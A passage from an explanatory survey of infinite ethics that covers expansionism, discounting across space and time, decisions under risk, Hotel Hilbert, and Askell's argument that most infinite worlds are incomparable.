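Methods that count outwards or forwards need an order, and under relativity that order can depend on who is measuring. Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, where happy people will be born at regular intervals for ever. If you visit, your spacecraft will set the planet moving very slightly, but this won't affect anybody's wellbeing. A moving planet traces a slanted line through space and time, so later births are slightly further from any starting point, and a growing region includes fewer of them. Expansionism therefore implies that your visit makes the world worse. But the people on the moving planet could just as well regard themselves as at rest, and by their measurements your visit makes the world better.

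We could always use the rest frame of the cosmic microwave background, as a discounter might. Everyone would then agree on the answer, but nudging a planet could still change how good the world is.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius considered two other repairs. One uses regions that lie in the future of one event and the past of another. All observers agree on the region for a given pair of events, but different pairs can give different results. The other repair uses the spacetime interval, but each region may then contain infinite value, which is the same problem that discount weights based on the interval have.

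Wilkinson avoids this by measuring intervals from a point in the agent's past, so that the agent can affect only a finite part of each region. One world is better than another if its total moves ahead and stays ahead when measured from at least one such point, and doesn't fall behind for good when measured from any other. By this rule, the two versions of Erid are equally good, because matching births lie at equal intervals and cancel out. The starting point matters less than it did for discounting, because different starting points may give different totals as long as they don't give opposite rankings. In curved spacetime, Wilkinson replaces the interval with its counterpart from general relativity and expects the method to work in most realistic cases, though there is no general proof.

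### What to do under uncertainty

A ranking of worlds isn't enough to decide which gambles to take. If world A is better than B, and B is better than C, we might still not know whether to choose B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. That depends on how much better A is than B, and most of these methods don't measure it.

Arntzenius's answer is to compare acts by first calculating the expected value at each location, then adding up these values within a growing region, as expansionism does. A coin toss between 2 units everywhere and 0 everywhere has an expected value of 1 at every location, so it beats a guarantee of 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

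Meacham objects that using regions makes population density too important. Suppose infinitely many people could each live in a one-metre cube, with a thousandth of a unit of wellbeing, or in a one-kilometre cube, with 1,000 units. Everyone is a million times better off in the larger cubes. But the smaller cubes contain a thousand times as much wellbeing per cubic metre, so Arntzenius's method favours them. The method also has trouble if we are unsure what kind of spacetime we live in, because nothing determines which region in one kind matches a given region in another. Meacham would instead add up the differences in expected value person by person, and reach a verdict only if the order in which people are counted doesn't affect the result.

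Calculating the expected value at each location can also conflict with preferring what is sure to turn out better. Wilkinson describes a new energy source that benefits people for a while but leaves pollution that harms people forever. The longer it takes to get working, the more people benefit. The table shows how each person's wellbeing would change compared with doing nothing, and the pattern continues without end.

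| Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 | 0 | +2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1/8 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Expected change | +1 | +1/4 | +1/16 | +1/64 |

Everybody's expected change is positive, so Arntzenius's method favours using the energy source. But whichever outcome occurs, each group after the one that benefits loses 1 unit in total, and there are infinitely many such groups. Using the energy source is therefore certain to make the world infinitely worse.

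Wilkinson would refuse it, because a decision rule should help us bring about better outcomes. The alternative rule first adds up the differences within each possible outcome, then takes the expectation. Following it would mean turning down something that improves every person's prospects. Meacham's proposal covers only cases with finitely many possible outcomes, so it doesn't apply to this example. Frank Hong and Jeffrey Sanford Russell show in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* that the same conflict affects many moral theories besides utilitarianism, and many ways of handling risk besides maximising expected value.

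Discounting avoids the conflict. If values stay within fixed bounds and the weights have a finite sum, the expected total is the same whether we add up over people or over outcomes first. But this is because discounting counts some of the outcomes in the table as improvements, since it shrinks the endless harm to a finite amount that an earlier benefit can outweigh.

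## Should position in space and time matter morally?

Discounting makes people count for less the further away they are. Expansionism, which compares worlds by their totals inside a growing region, gives everybody the same weight, but its ranking of two infinite worlds can depend on how value is arranged in them. On a stricter view, position makes no moral difference at all. If we also keep the Pareto principle for persons, this view leaves most infinite worlds unranked, though it may sound the most reasonable.

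### Counting nearer people for more

Few moral philosophers accept pure discounting. Askell quotes Frank Ramsey, for whom economists named the equation for discount rates, as calling pure discounting "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination. She also cites Henry Sidgwick, who held that when a person lives can't affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view".

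Even low discount rates have large effects. At 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs more than 20,000 deaths in 1,000 years' time. At 1 per cent per light-year, one death here outweighs more than 20,000 deaths 1,000 light-years away, which is still well within our galaxy. If we apply both rates, one death here today outweighs more than 400 million deaths 1,000 light-years away in 1,000 years' time.

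Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that a yearly discount rate is no better justified than a rate per yard. At 1 per cent a yard, somebody a ten-minute walk away would count for less than a 20,000th as much as somebody beside us. Pointing out that time differs from space doesn't help anyone who discounts to make the total value of an infinite universe finite, because they have to discount by distance too. They can reply instead that the rate can be tiny. At 1 per cent per light-year, the weights of any two people on Earth differ by less than one part in ten billion. But discounting by distance still has odd results. As Askell notes, it implies that we could improve the world by gathering happy people around us and moving unhappy people away, without changing how anybody fares.

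The best defence of discounting appeals to special ties. We owe more to our families, pupils and fellow citizens than to strangers, and they tend to live near us in both space and time. Parfit accepted that such ties matter, but thought we should discount for the ties themselves rather than for distance. Andreas Mogensen, in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022), defends a version of this view, which he calls discounting for kinship. He thinks it works best for decisions the whole world faces together, such as climate policy. Harry Lloyd, in *Time Discounting, Consistency, and Special Obligations* (2021), goes further and argues that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He compares this to the special obligations many philosophers already accept.

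Special ties depend on who is judging. I may put my child first and you may put yours first, and neither of us has to think that our own child's happiness adds more value to the world. Discounting also depends on who is judging if the weights are highest in the judge's present, since people 1,000 years from now would then count one of their deaths as worse than 20,000 of ours. Such discounting is therefore more plausible as a theory of what we owe to people than as a measure of how good the world is. Everyone could agree on the weights if they fell from some fixed early date, but then one ancient Roman would count for as much as hundreds of millions of us. Askell, crediting Carl Shulman, points out that inventing a time machine would then become one of our most important tasks.

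Special ties are also unlikely to make an infinite total finite. Parfit argued that a discount for kinship has to stop somewhere, because we owe something even to strangers. If every stranger keeps some minimum weight, however small, infinitely many strangers add up to an infinite total. If the weights keep falling towards zero, the total can be finite, but then some strangers count for almost nothing, which the appeal to family feeling was supposed to justify.

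Discounting also weakens the case for longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main priorities. Suppose humanity could last another billion years at its present size and level of welfare. Without discounting, cutting the risk of extinction today by one in a million is worth 1,000 years of everybody's present welfare. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, it is worth less than an hour. Everything that happens more than 1,000 years from now, even if humanity lasts for ever, is worth about a day and a half of everybody's present welfare. Settling other planets would raise these figures. But settlers can't travel faster than light, so the volume they occupy grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential discounting eventually outpaces that growth.

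But a finite total doesn't require a discount rate near 1 per cent. If there is a cap on how much value a region can hold, a rate of one part in a billion per year is enough, and at that rate the same cut in extinction risk would still be worth more than 600 years of present welfare. So someone who discounts only to avoid infinities can still give priority to the far future. To reject that priority, they would need a separate argument for a higher rate.

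### Letting the arrangement matter

Bostrom tests expansionism with Hotel Hilbert, which has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each. Suppose the guests in rooms 1, 4, 7, … are happy, with 1 unit of welfare each, and everyone else has 0:

1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

Now ask the happy guests to move, in order, to rooms 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, …, and the others to rooms 3, 6, 9, …. Every guest still has a room and every room still has a guest, but the pattern is now

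1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ….

Two-thirds of the guests along any long stretch of corridor are now happy, instead of one-third. Under expansionism, the move is therefore an improvement, even though nobody's welfare has changed.

Only moving infinitely many guests can have this effect. If two guests swap rooms, the outcome is equally good under expansionism but not under discounting. Bostrom suggests that this might be a fairly small concession for utilitarians, since they could still treat all persons as equals and add up value as usual in finite worlds.

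In another of Askell's examples, expansionism favors a world that is worse for infinitely many people and better for nobody. Two worlds each have infinitely many islands, with four people per island. Three people on every island are happy in the first world, but only one is in the second, and the rest are miserable. The same people exist in both worlds, but many live on different islands. Since both worlds have infinitely many happy people, we can place them so that everyone who is happy in the first world is also happy in the second, along with infinitely many people who are miserable in the first. Expansionism still favors the first world because it has more happy people per island.

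The philosopher James Cain described a similar conflict in 1995. Immortal people are spread evenly through infinite space, and at first one of them suffers while everyone else is happy. The suffering then spreads outwards in a growing sphere, and anyone it reaches suffers for ever. At every moment, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, but each person is happy for a limited time and then suffers for eternity. In a second world, a sphere of happiness spreads through a suffering population in the same way. The first world is better at every moment, even though every person would be better off in the second.

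Expansionism gives no single answer in this case, because the result depends on how fast the region grows in space compared with time. Suppose, for simplicity, that the people live along a line. Five-sixths of the life inside the region is happy if the region spreads along the line three times as fast as the suffering does, but only one-sixth is happy if it spreads a third as fast.

Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, gives a version in which every total is finite. Person 1 has −2 in period 1 and +4 in period 2, person 2 has −8 in period 2 and +16 in period 3, and each later person's figures are four times the previous person's. Every life is worth living, with lifetime totals of 2, 8, 32, …. But every period is bad, with totals of −2, −4, −16, …, because the younger person's suffering exceeds the older person's happiness. Pareto for persons therefore ranks this world above one where the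 same people have 0 throughout, while Pareto for periods ranks it below. The joys and pains don't have to keep growing. If everybody has −1 and then +2, and each generation is three times as large as the last, every life is still worth living and every period is still bad.

Cain thought that cases like his refute theories that give priority to positions, and Askell also sides with persons, on the ground that ethics is about how people fare. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) would give up Pareto for persons instead. He imagines an endless line of people in which we must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. The first option seems clearly worse. But infinitely many people, such as those in places 5, 15 and 25, survive only under the first option. Adapting an argument of Askell's, Wilkinson shows that anyone who accepts Pareto for persons, along with some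 assumptions that are hard to deny, can't rank the two options. He finds this harder to believe than anything expansionism implies.

Wilkinson also denies that caring about arrangement is partial. Impartiality, he argues, requires us to treat equally large groups of beneficiaries alike, but we can measure the size of an infinite group in more than one way. We can match every second person one to one with every fifth person, so the two groups are equally large in one sense. But the group of every second person is denser along the line, and Wilkinson sees no reason to prefer matching to density as the measure of size. He admits that density suits positions better than persons, since a group of people could become "larger" just by moving closer together, as happens in Hotel Hilbert. His argument will therefore mostly persuade those who already think that value belongs to places.

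Jonsson proposes a compromise in which the locations are "people at times", such as the person born in 2300, whoever that turns out to be. He applies it to Parfit's famous choice between conserving a natural resource and using it up. Suppose that successive generations would have 2, 2, 2, 2, … if we conserve it and 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, … if we use it up. Conservation looks better, but our choice would affect who meets whom and so who is born. Within a few generations, the two futures would have nobody in common, so we could not use Pareto for persons to compare them. Jonsson can compare whoever is born at each date, so he can rank conservation higher. He also gets the intuitive answer in his own example, where every life is worth living. But his view can still conflict with Pareto for persons if our choice changes when particular people are born.

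### Giving position no role

If position makes no difference, it seems natural to accept unrestricted anonymity, the principle that any rearrangement of welfare among people leaves a world equally good. This principle can conflict with Pareto even when everybody gains. Suppose that for every integer n, exactly one person has welfare n. If everybody's welfare then rises by 1, the person who had 5 has 6, the person who had 4 has 5, and so on. There is still exactly one person at each level, so unrestricted anonymity implies that the two worlds are equally good, even though everybody is better off in the second.

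One could give up Pareto and hold that only experiences matter, regardless of who has them. Parfit's view of personal identity lends some support to this position. Askell objects that if only experiences matter, we can't distinguish a world where infinitely many people each live for one good day from a world where the same people each live for 100,000 equally good days, since both contain infinitely many good days.

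A weaker kind of impartiality is compatible with Pareto. It requires only that a ranking doesn't depend on which particular people are in which situations. Askell includes it among four axioms:

- Pareto for persons, including the rule that two worlds are equally good if everybody fares the same in both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
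- Qualitativeness: if two pairs of worlds differ only in who is who, they have the same ranking.
- The permutation principle: for any pair of worlds, and any way of reassigning people to the roles in them, there is a pair of worlds with those roles reassigned.

These axioms rule out discounting even in a world of two people. Suppose Ann is born early and Ben late, and a discounter would rather give 1 unit to Ann than to Ben. If they swap birth dates, the discounter must prefer giving the unit to Ben. But by Pareto, only how Ann and Ben fare matters, not when they are born, so the two preferences contradict each other.

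Askell's four-world argument applies the same method to infinite worlds. It uses the islands again, but with entirely different people in each world. In a world called Clement, three people on every island are happy and one is miserable. In another called Stormy, one person on every island is happy and three are miserable. Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy.

We can pair each person in Clement with a person in Stormy so that the pairs form three infinite groups. In group 1, both partners are happy. In group 2, the partner in Clement is miserable and the partner in Stormy is happy. In group 3, both are miserable. This pairing can include everyone because both worlds have infinitely many happy and infinitely many miserable people. If partners then exchange roles, we get two new worlds.

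| World | Who lives there | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | Clement's people | happy | miserable | miserable |
| Duplicate Stormy | Clement's people | happy | happy | miserable |
| Stormy | Stormy's people | happy | happy | miserable |
| Duplicate Clement | Stormy's people | happy | miserable | miserable |

Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Then Duplicate Clement is at least as good as Duplicate Stormy, because only the people have changed. Stormy is better than Duplicate Clement by Pareto, because group 2 is better off and nobody is worse off. Duplicate Stormy is better than Clement for the same reason. By transitivity, Clement is better than itself, which is impossible. So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy.

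If we pair infinitely many miserable people in Stormy with happy people in Clement, the same argument shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement either, so the two worlds are incomparable. This would be true even if 999 in every 1,000 islanders were happy in Clement and only 1 in 1,000 in Stormy, since the argument works whenever both worlds have infinitely many people at each level. Askell extends the argument to worlds that share some or all of their people. She expects almost all infinite worlds to have infinitely many people at every possible level of welfare, and concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable.

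Each axiom has critics. The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects transitivity because he thinks what matters in comparing two outcomes can depend on which outcomes we are comparing. Someone who thinks people couldn't have had different parents might reject the permutation principle, since some exchanges of roles would make a son the father of his own father. Askell replies that the exchange only has to be logically possible, and that it would be strange if facts about ancestry made Clement and Stormy comparable. Rejecting qualitativeness would mean that two otherwise identical choices could have different answers just because one involves Barack Obama and the other an exact counterpart. Rejecting Pareto for persons, as Wilkinson does, is perhaps the most appealing way out, but it brings back the problem of Hotel Hilbert.

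### How much can we still compare?

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, work out how much a ranking of worlds can compare if it keeps Pareto for persons and this weaker form of impartiality, permutation invariance. They consider worlds with the same people and finitely many welfare levels. Permutation invariance requires that if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when we reassign welfare among people in the same way in both. They also assume that averaging both worlds with a third, person by person and in the same proportions, preserves the ranking.

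They prove that adding up the differences in welfare between two worlds gives the most complete ranking that satisfies these conditions. If this method can't compare two worlds, no other ranking that satisfies the conditions can. When there are finitely many welfare levels, the method ranks any two worlds unless infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose.

The averaging condition is disputable because it excludes some kinds of egalitarianism. But Goodman and Lederman don't need it when there are only two levels of welfare, as in Wilkinson's choice between killing every second and every fifth person. An egalitarian who accepts Pareto and permutation invariance therefore can't rank those options either. The theorem doesn't extend to worlds with infinitely many levels of welfare, so more complete rankings may be possible there.

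### What this means for our choices

If our acts affect only finitely many people, we can rank the outcomes by adding up the differences. Askell considers acts whose effects never end. Suppose we can cure 50 sick people. Curing them will change who is born for the rest of time, but whatever we do, infinitely many future people will be happy and infinitely many unhappy. The two outcomes are then incomparable. If an act is wrong only when some alternative has a better outcome, it isn't wrong to leave the 50 people sick. And if an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, neither option is right.

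A duty to help people nearby may not avoid the problem, even though it doesn't depend on which outcome is better. Askell argues that most people who believe in such duties would also accept a very weak principle about outcomes, that it is wrong to make infinitely many people worse off and nobody better off. She then adds two duplicates of the original choice, with people reassigned so that the six acts form a circle. Each act is wrong when the only alternative is the act before it, either because of the duty to help or because infinitely many people would be worse off. If adding more options can't make a wrong act right, somebody who could choose any of the six would act wrongly whatever they did. The same problem arises if the choice involves torturing 50 people rather than leaving them sick.

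The problem remains even if the universe is probably finite. Askell gives a similar argument with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of an infinite outcome. If we keep versions of her axioms for choices under uncertainty, and refuse to risk harming infinitely many people when there is no chance of benefiting infinitely many, we can't say both that curing the 50 people is permissible and that leaving them sick is wrong. Torturing people could then be permissible merely because the universe might be infinite, which Askell describes as a kind of moral nihilism.
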